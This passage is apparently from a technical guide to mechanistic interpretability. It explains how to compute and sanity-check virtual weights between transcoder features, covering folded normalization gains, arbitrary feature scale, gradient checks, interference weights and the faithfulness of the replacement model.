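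Each Lorsa head reads one direction and writes one direction, so its connections to transcoder features are ordinary dot products. The head in the running example has this form. It reads (1, 0, 0) and writes (0, 0, −1). The fixed weight from the source to the head is (2, 2, 1) · (1, 0, 0) = 2, and the fixed weight from the head to the target is (0, 0, −1) · (1, −1, 2) = −2. Their product, −4, is the fixed part of the attention route. If we treat the head as a node with its own activation, its connection to the target is residual-direct, with a virtual weight of −2 on every text. The attention weight α then affects only the step from the source to the head.

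## Normalization, feature scale and how to catch a wrong value

In most language models, the target's encoder reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, but the formulas for V_st assume that it reads the residual stream itself. The virtual weight should include the fixed part of the normalization but must exclude the part that changes with the text.

### Folding the fixed part into the encoder

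The simpler of the two common kinds of normalization is RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / ρ, with ρ = √(mean of the squared coordinates of x)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and g is the gain, a vector learned during training and fixed afterwards. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also centres the input before computing ρ, by subtracting the mean of the coordinates from each one, and adds a fixed bias vector at the end.

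With RMSNorm, the target's preactivation is

h_t = e_t · (g ⊙ x) / ρ + b_t = (g ⊙ e_t) · x / ρ + b_t

The two forms are equal because multiplying the encoder's coordinates by the gain gives the same dot product as multiplying the stream's. The folded encoder g ⊙ e_t therefore replaces e_t in the virtual weight. For LayerNorm, we must also centre the folded encoder by subtracting the average of its coordinates from each one. The bias vector only adds a constant to the preactivation.

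In the running example, suppose the gain is (1, 2, 1). The encoder (1, −1, 2) becomes (1, −2, 2). The cross-layer source has written D1 + D2 = (2, 2, 1) per unit of activation by the time the target reads, so

V_st = 2 × 1 + 2 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = 0

Without the gain, the weight was 2, so a researcher who forgot the gain would report a strong connection where there is none. The table also includes the layer 1 feature that writes (1, 2, 0).

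| Source writes | Gain ignored | Gain folded in (RMSNorm) | Gain and centring folded in (LayerNorm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1) | 2 | 0 | −5/3 |
| (1, 2, 0) | −1 | −3 | −4 |

The order of the steps matters for LayerNorm. Centring the encoder before multiplying it by the gain would give −14/3 instead of −5/3 in the first row.

Centring has such a large effect here because it removes one of only three dimensions. According to a comment in *layer_norm_pre.py* in TransformerLens, an interpretability library, centring deletes one direction of the residual space. In GPT-2 small, that is one direction out of 768. The comment adds that one can instead centre everything that writes to the residual stream, so centring the decoder vectors gives the same virtual weights as centring the encoder vectors.

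### What the encoder saw in training

Whether to fold the gain into the virtual weight depends on which vector the transcoder took as input during training. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs on the MLP's input after LayerNorm, so any gain in that LayerNorm belongs in the virtual weight. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the predecessor of *Gemma Scope 2*, first moved the gain into the MLP's input matrix and then trained its transcoders on what was left, x / ρ. These encoders already apply to the residual stream's coordinates, so multiplying them by the gain would count it twice, which in the example turns the correct weight of 0 into −4.

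You can't always tell from the name of the place where a transcoder reads whether its input includes the gain. The sample configuration in OpenMOSS's *Transcoder (Per-Layer Transcoder)* reads from a point called "ln2.hook_normalized". If the library has folded the gain into the MLP's weights, the vector at that point does not include it. If a transcoder reads the raw stream, there is no gain to fold and no denominator.

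The way a model stores its gain can also cause errors. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) notes that Gemma 2 adds 1 to the stored parameter before using it. A gain of (1, 2, 1) would appear in the file as (0, 1, 0). Multiplying the encoder by these stored numbers would give (0, −1, 0) and a virtual weight of −2.

Many training programs also rescale the data. Draye and colleagues divide activations by a factor estimated from the first batches, so that the vectors have a length of about 1. The resulting transcoder's weights are correct only for the rescaled activations. To return to the model's units, we divide the encoder vectors by the input factor and multiply each decoder vector by the factor for the output it predicts.

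For a per-layer transcoder, forgetting this correction multiplies all the weights between two layers by the same wrong constant. For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), it can also change the relative sizes of the terms in the sum. If we ignore the gain again, D1 and D2 each contribute 1 to the weight of 2. If training had divided layer 1's output by 2, layer 2's output by 6 and the target's input by 2, the correct weight would be (2 × 1 + 6 × 1) / 2 = 4.

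*Gemma Scope* is an exception because its virtual weights are the same in scaled and unscaled units. RMSNorm without a gain always gives a vector of length √d_model, and the training divided both inputs and outputs by this number. The factor in the source's decoder therefore cancels the factor in the target's encoder.

### What the denominator changes

The denominator ρ depends on the stream, so no fixed vector can absorb it. The exact residual-direct contribution in the replacement model is

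z_s V_st / ρ_t

where V_st uses the folded encoder and ρ_t is the denominator at the target's token and layer. A CLT source writes in several layers, but the target reads the stream only once, so the same denominator applies to the whole sum.

Dunefsky and colleagues make this correction by multiplying the target's vector by a scaling constant. They describe the constant as the stream vector's length before LayerNorm divided by its length after, but a multiplier has to be the inverse of that ratio.

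Since ρ_t is positive, a contribution always has the sign of V_st. All sources of one target at one token share the same denominator, so dividing by it doesn't change their ranking by z_s V_st or their relative sizes.

Comparisons between tokens are less safe because the denominator can change. The source that writes (1, 2, 0) has a folded weight of −3 and an activation of 2. If the target reads the stream (5, 1, 1), the denominator is 3 and the source contributes −6 / 3 = −2. If the stream at another token is (10, 2, 2), the denominator is 6 and the source contributes −1. Even if the source's activation rose to 3 at the second token, with the denominator still at 6, it would contribute only −1.5.

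Targets in different layers also have different normalization denominators. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, so a virtual weight of 1 to a late target tends to have less effect than a weight of 1 to an early one, unless larger gains or encoder vectors make up for it.

Paths through attention involve more denominators, because each head also reads a normalized copy of the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare. It also complicates the earlier test of whether attention could reverse the sign of a connection between neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small. Before comparing the heads' fixed parts with V_st, one would have to fold in the attention sublayer's gain and divide by the smallest denominator likely to occur there.

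### When the source changes the denominator

The formula treats ρ_t as a constant, but the source's own output is part of the stream. In the first case above, the source writes (2, 4, 0) to the stream. Without it, the stream would be (3, −3, 1) instead of (5, 1, 1), and the denominator would fall from 3 to about 2.52. The table shows the target's preactivation without its bias.

| | With the source | Without it | Effect of the source |
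|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator held at 3 | 1.67 | 3.67 | −2 |
| Denominator recomputed | 1.67 | 4.37 | −2.70 |

In this case the frozen denominator hides about a quarter of the effect. Real streams contain the outputs of many more components, so a single feature usually changes the denominator much less. Large interventions on many features can change it more. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in the original model and in the local replacement model, which keeps its denominators frozen. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers, the directions of the changes stayed correlated, but their sizes could differ greatly. The researchers suspect the frozen denominators are the reason.

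A more direct test is to compare models with and without normalization. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. In the ordinary GPT-2 small, each attention head's calculated contribution to the output scores differed from its measured direct effect. Without LayerNorm, the two matched. This supports the idea that normalization causes the difference between linear attributions and true direct effects. But removing LayerNorm didn't improve attribution patching, a fast approximation to intervention experiments that also has to go through attention and the MLPs. The nonlinearities there seem to matter more for that method.

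Elhage and colleagues suggested avoiding the problem in a different way, by training models with batch normalization. After training, batch normalization uses fixed averages, so it folds into the weights and leaves no denominator.

### Models that also normalize the MLP's output

Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each sublayer before adding it to the stream. If a transcoder predicts the MLP's output before this step, its decoder vectors are not yet what the stream receives. For a per-layer transcoder, the contribution becomes

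z_s (ê_t · (g_out ⊙ d_s)) / (ρ_t ρ_out)

where ê_t is the folded encoder, and g_out and ρ_out are the gain and denominator of the output normalization in the source's layer. The expression in the inner brackets is fixed, so we can fold the output gain into the decoder. The second denominator varies with the text. It doesn't change the sign, and it is the same for all sources in one layer, but a ranking that includes sources from several layers is no longer safe.

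For a CLT, even the sign of the connection can change, because each output layer has its own denominator. The earlier target u in layer 4, whose encoder vector is (1, −1, 0), receives 1, −1 and 1 from the source's three decoder vectors. If all gains are 1, the total is 1 on a text where the output denominators are all 1, and ½ − 2 + ½ = −1 on a text where they are 2, ½ and 2. The source excites the target on the first text and inhibits it on the second through the residual stream alone, so no single fixed number describes the connection.

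Training the transcoder to predict the output after the second normalization avoids this. Its decoder vectors are then exactly what it adds to the stream, and the original formula holds. Which case applies depends on exactly where the transcoder writes. *circuit-tracer* requires users who add their own transcoders to supply a configuration file that specifies where each one reads and writes.

### The arbitrary scale of a feature

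A feature's activation has no natural unit. For any positive number c, a ReLU satisfies

ReLU(c (e · x + b)) = c · ReLU(e · x + b)

If we multiply a feature's encoder and bias by c and divide all its decoder vectors by c, the activation grows by a factor of c and the transcoder's output stays the same. The virtual weights do not. If we rescale the source by c_s and the target by c_t, then

V_st becomes V_st × c_t / c_s

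If we ignore the gain, the cross-layer source from the earlier example has a weight of 2 to the target. With an activation of 1.5, it contributes 3 before division by the denominator. Rescaling the source by 10 raises its activation to 15 and lowers its weight to 0.2. Its contribution is still 3, but it would now rank well below a source with weight 1 in a list of the target's largest weights.

Some quantities don't depend on the choice of feature scale. Rescaling the sources leaves their contributions z_s V_st unchanged, and rescaling the target multiplies all of them by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. The product of the weights along a chain also doesn't depend on the scale of the features in the middle. In the earlier chain from A through B to the target, rescaling B by 10 changes the weights from 2 and ½ to 20 and 0.05, and their product is still 1.

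WeightLens, the earlier method, keeps only sources with outlying weights to a target. Rescaling the target multiplies all the weights to it by the same factor, so the selection doesn't change, but rescaling a single source can change whether that source is kept.

Other activation functions restrict this rescaling. With a JumpReLU, the threshold must also be multiplied by c. With Top-k, increasing one feature's preactivation could push another feature out of the top k, so in general the output stays unchanged only if every feature in the layer is scaled by the same factor.

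The usual training losses don't set a feature's scale in a useful way. Dunefsky and colleagues penalize the sum of the activations. Halving a feature's activation and doubling its decoder vector halves this penalty without reducing accuracy, so the loss pushes training toward small activations and long decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that multiplies the activation by the length of the decoders, so rescaling has no effect on it. The feature's scale then depends on its initial value and the course of training.

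Weights from different sources can therefore be compared only under a stated convention. A common choice is to give every feature a decoder of length 1. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for the neurons of ordinary MLPs by normalizing the output weights and multiplying the activations by the original lengths. For a ReLU feature, we can multiply the encoder vector and bias by the decoder's original length, so that the activation equals the length of the vector the feature writes. A virtual weight then measures how much longer an active target's output becomes per unit of length that the source writes, before the division by ρ_t.

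A CLT feature has several decoder vectors, so its length depends on which of them are counted. In the example, joining D1, D2 and D3 into one vector gives a length of √17, or about 4.1, and dividing by it reduces the weight from 2 to 0.49. Counting only D1 gives a length of √5 and a weight of 0.89. The joined length includes output that an early target never reads, so a feature that writes mainly to late layers looks weakly connected to early targets.

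Another option is to multiply V_st by the source's typical activation, such as its average over the tokens on which it is active. If V_st is 2 and that average is 1.5, the score is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Rescaling the source's activation by 10 leaves the score unchanged, since 0.2 × 15 = 3. The score measures how much the source usually contributes, rather than how much it would contribute per arbitrary unit of activation. But the average depends on the texts used, so the score is no longer a function of the weights alone. It also keeps the target's scale, so comparing different targets requires dividing by each target's typical activation.

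The choice of convention should come after all the folding, because folding an output gain or a training factor into a decoder of length 1 can change that length.

### Checking a weight with a gradient

Most of these mistakes produce plausible numbers. A gradient calculated by the model's own code provides an independent check, which takes only one prompt to start with:

1. Run the model and its transcoders in 32-bit precision. Choose a source and a target at the same token, and record the target's denominator ρ_t.
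2. Stop gradients at every MLP output, every attention output and every normalization denominator, so that these behave as constants.
3. Differentiate the target's preactivation with respect to the source's activation. In practice, this means computing the gradient at the stream just after each MLP from layer ℓ_s to layer ℓ_t − 1, taking its dot product with the source's decoder vector for that layer, and adding the results.
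4. Multiply the total by ρ_t and compare it with V_st.

The two numbers should agree except for rounding error. Step 3 uses the preactivation because the activation has zero gradient when the target is inactive. The source can be inactive as well, since the derivative measures what it would contribute if its activation rose.

An edge from an attribution graph is not a substitute, because it also includes what attention heads carry.

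It is worth testing at least two tokens, because a wrong value can match the gradient on one by coincidence. For the source that writes (1, 2, 0), the correct gradient on the stream (5, 1, 1) is −3 / 3 = −1. A calculation that omits both the gain and the denominator also gives −1, but it doesn't match the gradient on the stream (10, 2, 2), which is −0.5. If the stops in step 2 leave out the denominator, the gradient on the first stream is about −1.43, because it includes the source's effect on the denominator.

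Testing pairs in both neighbouring and distant layers helps too, because only distant pairs involve several decoder vectors. The calculation doesn't need much hardware. The tutorial for *circuit-tracer*, which covers Gemma-2 2B, runs on a free Google Colab GPU.

The gradient and the virtual weight can match even when the encoder reads from a place the transcoder wasn't trained on. Comparing the transcoder's output with the real MLP's output on the same prompt usually reveals this error, because a transcoder with the wrong input reconstructs the MLP's output badly.

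This mistake is easy to make with the Pythia models because their attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel. Code written for GPT-2 would give the encoder the residual stream after attention instead of before it. One advantage of the parallel design is that, between MLPs in neighbouring layers, no attention head can pass on the source's output before the target reads it, so the residual-direct path is the entire direct connection.

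In the table, "check value" means the result of step 4.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The check value matches the entry with source and target swapped | transposed matrices |
| V_st differs from the check value by exactly ê_t · d_s(ℓ_t) | the sum includes the decoder for the target's own layer |
| V_st is zero for every pair in neighbouring layers | the sum leaves out the source's own layer |
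| The ratio of V_st to the check value varies from pair to pair, sometimes with the wrong sign | gain omitted, applied twice or read without the added 1 |
| In per-layer transcoders, the ratio is the same wrong number for all pairs between two layers | inputs or outputs standardized in training but not folded back |
| The check value changes from token to token | gradients flow through attention or a denominator, or the model also normalizes MLP outputs |
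| V_st matches the check value, but the transcoder reconstructs the MLP badly | the encoder reads the wrong vector, such as the stream after attention in Pythia |

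## What a large virtual weight does and does not show

A correctly calculated virtual weight can be large without showing anything about what the model does, partly because there are so many virtual weights. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model has 10 million features over 17 layers, or about 588,000 per layer. The 17 layers form 136 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, which gives about 4.7 × 10¹³ pairs of source and target features. Storing their weights at two bytes each would take 94 terabytes.

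Researchers therefore compute the weights of a few chosen features, or of the features that are active on a narrow task. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues used 2,931 features from the 18-layer model, which form at most 4.3 million pairs. They also used a similarly restricted set from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the connections made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

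Addition features are unusually easy to label, because one can run all 10,000 problems and see exactly when each feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues had only ordinary text to go on, they mistook a 6 + 9 feature for one that represents sums ending in 5. A weight can therefore look strange just because one of the two features is mislabelled.

### Large values by chance

Two unrelated directions rarely have a dot product of exactly zero. If we pick two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first is (1, 0, …, 0). The dot product is then the first coordinate of the second vector. That vector's squared coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The dot product therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

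In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of these dot products is about 0.016. The largest of 10 million would typically be between 0.08 and 0.09, more than five times the standard deviation. A cut-off at three standard deviations, like the one in WeightLens, would let through about 1,600 of 588,000 random sources. This is one reason it helps that WeightLens then checks its candidates by running the model.

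To compare a real weight with this baseline, we divide it by the lengths of the source's effective decoder and the target's folded encoder. This gives their cosine, which doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the features. In the running example, ignoring the gain, the cross-layer source writes (2, 2, 1) and the target reads (1, −1, 2), so the weight is 2 and the cosine is about 0.27. In three dimensions, 73% of random pairs have a larger cosine in absolute value, so this weight is not unusually large. In 4,096 dimensions, the same cosine would be 17 standard deviations from zero.

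Related features often point in similar directions, so cosines between trained directions can spread more widely than cosines between random ones. A cosine far outside the random range shows that the two directions are related, but not that the model uses the connection. Training also could not remove all the small weights. For 49,152 one-to-one connections in 768 dimensions, the rank limit requires stray weights of about 0.036, which is almost exactly what random directions would give.

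### Interference weights

Chen and colleagues present the fixed weights of a cross-layer transcoder as a global view of how concepts interact, which researchers can get without running attributions over large datasets. The main obstacle is interference weights, which are virtual weights that exist because many features share few dimensions, and that either have no useful effect on the model's behaviour or harm it.

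Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) described weight superposition, the idea that if features share dimensions, the weights between them must too. Suppose a source feature writes a unit direction a and a target feature reads the same direction, so their virtual weight is 1. A second source's vector has cosine 0.5 with a, and a second target's vector has cosine 0.4 with a. If all the vectors have length 1, the shared direction alone gives the second pair a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, whether or not that connection is useful. Other dimensions may add to this weight or cancel it.

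Training can leave such weights in place because the model can then represent an extra feature with little added error. Suppose a model has to copy two features through a single dimension, writing the first as 1 and the second as −1. Each feature has a weight of 1 to its own copy and −1 to the other's copy. When only one feature is active, a ReLU turns the unwanted negative input into zero, so there is no error. When both are active at strength 1, they cancel and the model copies neither, but this error is rare if the two features rarely occur together.

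Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied larger versions of this problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained two models to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. When they replaced copying with a more complicated circuit, using 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off on size could separate them.

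Interference can be defined in two ways. One definition compares each weight with the weight an ideal model without the bottleneck would have. The other depends on whether removing the weight makes the loss worse. Both require too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, because the first involves fitting a full matrix of ideal weights and the second involves a separate test for each pair of features.

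The evidence from larger models is less direct. Ameisen and colleagues looked up the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They then took 1,000 features from their addition graphs and recorded which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They call this result suggestive rather than conclusive because some of these pairs might be active together in other texts. The test provides little evidence about negative weights, since a strongly inhibitory connection may itself prevent the target from being active alongside the source.

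In the running example, suppose another source writes (1, 0, 1). Its weight to the target is 1 + 2 = 3, larger than the cross-layer source's weight of 2. If this source is active only in Hebrew text, where other inputs always keep the target far below its threshold, the weight of 3 never changes the target's activation.

Some methods multiply each weight by a measure of how often or how strongly its two ends are active together. Ameisen and colleagues do this for features, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) does it for parts of weight matrices. But such corrections can miss inhibition.

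### Measuring interference in a one-layer model

Turner and colleagues tested weights by their effect on the predictions of a one-layer model, which was small enough for this. The model has no normalization and a 256-dimensional residual stream. With a 4,096-feature transcoder for its MLP, its 2.9 million parameters expand into the roughly 331 million fixed weights mentioned earlier. A one-layer model has no weights between transcoder features, but its weights from tokens to features and from features to next-token scores are dot products of the same kind and pass through the same narrow residual stream.

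Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predicted probabilities, estimated over about 537 million tokens. For a weight w to the score of one token, it is

½ w² × average of z² p (1 − p)

where z is the source's activation and p is the probability the model gives that token. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 contributes 0.08 when z is 1. A weight of 4 to a token with probability one in a million contributes 0.000008, ten thousand times less. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if its target is never a plausible next token when the source is active.

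Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. For a weight to a token's score, the change in loss at one position is

log(1 − p (1 − e^(−zw)))

plus zw if that token is the correct one. Take w = 1, z = 1 and p = 0.2 again. Removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.135 when the token is wrong and raises it by about 0.865 when the token is right. In such cases, the weight is helpful on average if the token turns out to be right more than 13.5% of the time.

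The clearest interference weight appeared when the model completed the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The correct token after "IN" is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The effect is small because other paths outweigh it. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible upper-case continuations.

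Raw weights work well for some features. A feature for Chinese text has its largest positive weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European" and "fran", and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the results. But for a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest raw weights go to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves those tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

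Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each of the six families of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The size of the virtual weight did not consistently separate helpful weights from harmful ones in this way.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token.

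| Share of weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level of pruning. So most virtual weights in this model are unnecessary, but their size is a poor way to tell which ones.

The remaining weights are still too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and the other roughly 40% were harmful on average. Many of the helpful weights contribute very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of all weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99% of the helpfulness would require 13.6% of all weights, or about 45 million.

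These proportions may not carry over to other models. The loss was still falling when training stopped, and longer training might have removed more of the harmful weights. The transcoder also had several polysemantic features. The "utions" example doesn't depend on the transcoder, however, because it connects one token directly to the score of another.

Nobody can remove a single virtual weight from the original model without changing others. Suppose we want to remove the weight of 2 between the source that writes (2, 2, 1) and the target by changing what the target reads. The smallest change that brings this weight to 0 turns (1, −1, 2) into (5/9, −13/9, 16/9). But it also changes the target's weight with the source that writes (1, 2, 0), from −1 to about −2.3. Turner and colleagues could remove weights one at a time only because they had written each one out separately. A harmful weight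 may therefore be an unavoidable side effect of a helpful one.

### Better units or sparser connections

Turner and colleagues suspect that a better filter would not make the model sparse, and that the problem is the basis, the set of units that the weights connect. If 100 word endings all raise the scores of the same 100 tokens, describing this token by token takes 10,000 weights, while describing it with one unit that stands for the whole group takes 200. All 10,000 weights may be helpful, so a filter that keeps helpful weights would not find the shorter description.

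Another approach is to make the connections sparse during training. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, tried this on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Each virtual weight has a mask that is either 0 or 1, and a penalty pushes the masks towards 0. A feature's preactivation is then the sum of its inputs through the unmasked weights only:

h_t = sum over sources s of M_st V_st z_s

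where M_st is the mask. The mask is the same for every text, so two features are either always connected or never connected. Drori trained sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs alongside the transcoders, but took the attention patterns from the original model. The training also included an ordinary pass without masks, to keep the features close to the original model's activations.

Reconstruction became more accurate as the number of connections increased, and in a run with a median of about 100 connections per live feature, many features and connections looked interpretable. But many features never became active, which also happened in transcoders trained in the standard way. Drori doubted that the result offered much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries.

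The method is hard to scale because it needs a mask for every pair of features. For the 10-million-feature CLT, that would mean 4.7 × 10¹³ masks. Drori proposed using co-activation to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate connections per feature and training masks only for those. The choice of units can also increase the number of connections. A later feature that responds to animals in general may need separate connections from features for elephants, lizards and cats, and can end up with hundreds of inputs where one "animal" feature would have been enough.

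### From the replacement model to the original

Even a virtual weight that is exact and important in the replacement model may not describe the original model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different methods. A transcoder can likewise reproduce an MLP's outputs without using the MLP's mechanism.

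The true connections are known in the Boolean toy model from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Four first-layer neurons compute the two XORs, and one second-layer neuron combines their outputs, with a virtual weight of 1 from each. A CLT with 32 features per layer reproduced the outputs on all 16 possible inputs without ever activating a second-layer feature. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly from them. Any virtual weights into the CLT's second layer therefore have no effect on the output, and the four real connections don't appear in the CLT.

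The same work looks for signs of this in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders trained together on the same model had similar numbers across layers. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth. Both results would follow if CLTs moved later steps into early features, but they don't prove it, because nobody knows the true circuits of these models.

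Intervention experiments can't verify a direct connection, because constrained patching nearly guarantees the predicted effect. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A is bound to suppress B, so the informative test is whether C also falls.

Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the attribution graph with the effect of switching the first feature off in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. This supports the graphs as a whole, but it can't be read as a success rate for virtual weights, because the influence scores include indirect paths and some of the agreement on direct paths was guaranteed.

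The earlier comparison of perturbations in the two models is a broader test. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Both models had their attention patterns frozen, so attention can't explain the difference.

Even when the predicted and actual changes in the residual stream have a cosine of 0.8, the prediction for a single target can be far off. In the running example, suppose the replacement model predicts a change of (2, 2, 1) in the stream, which should raise the target's preactivation by 2. If the original model's change has the same length and a cosine of 0.8 with the prediction, the actual effect can be anywhere from about −2.6 to 5.8, depending on the direction of the error. In thousands of dimensions, an error usually has only a small component along any one encoder vector, so most targets would be much closer to the prediction.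 Still, good average agreement doesn't guarantee that the predicted sign of a particular effect is correct. Some of the agreement may also be automatic, since the residual stream carries the original perturbation forward in both models.

### Features that copy neurons

Some transcoder features are near copies of single neurons, so one can compare V between them with the original model's weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a feature as a copy if its encoder and decoder vectors each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 to the neuron's corresponding vectors. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58% of feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter one.

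If the source and target are both neuron features in per-layer transcoders, V should approximate a virtual weight between two neurons, apart from the features' scale. All the models in this comparison have gated MLPs, so each pair of neurons has two such weights, one through w_in and one through w_gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a strongly active gated neuron responds mainly to one direction, w_in + w_gate or w_in − w_gate, depending on the sign of its activation. V should therefore approximate the sum or difference of those two weights.

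The approximation is good enough only for strong connections. If each feature has a cosine of 0.7 with its neuron and all vectors have length 1, V includes the neurons' own dot product scaled by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The rest of each feature's vector adds noise, which in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.014 if those parts are random. A neuron-to-neuron weight of 0.1 becomes about 0.05, well above the noise, but a weight of 0.02 becomes about 0.01, too small to distinguish from it. Calculating the weight directly from the neurons avoids this loss.

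The weight between the matching neurons in the original model can also be computed without a prompt, so checking a large V against it takes little compute. If the two weights have the same sign and a similar relative size, the original model has that connection. This doesn't rule out interference, because neurons also interact through the crowded residual stream.

We have less reason to expect V to match anything in the original model for the remaining features. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of a transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two matrices of derivatives had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the other features alone reached only about 0.05.

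Many features also fail to reappear when training starts from a different random seed. In transcoders with a million features for that layer, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second run, and these made up 13.7% of activations. A virtual weight can reappear only if both of its features do. If another layer behaved the same way and matches were independent, fewer than 2% of pairs of active features would appear in both runs.

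Early layers have few neuron features, so weights between early features are mostly of this less certain kind. The same may be true of connections across many layers, because the CLT features that write most to later layers tend not to match neurons. This correlation is between −0.59 and −0.93 in two open-source CLTs. Shabalin and Piotrowski take it as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are not faithful to the original model.

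A feature can be meaningful even if it doesn't match a neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer, and transcoder features combined two to four neurons to represent the colour more cleanly. A virtual weight from such a feature could describe a real connection that no single pair of neurons reveals. The derivative test also covers only small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not compare the two kinds of feature under larger interventions.
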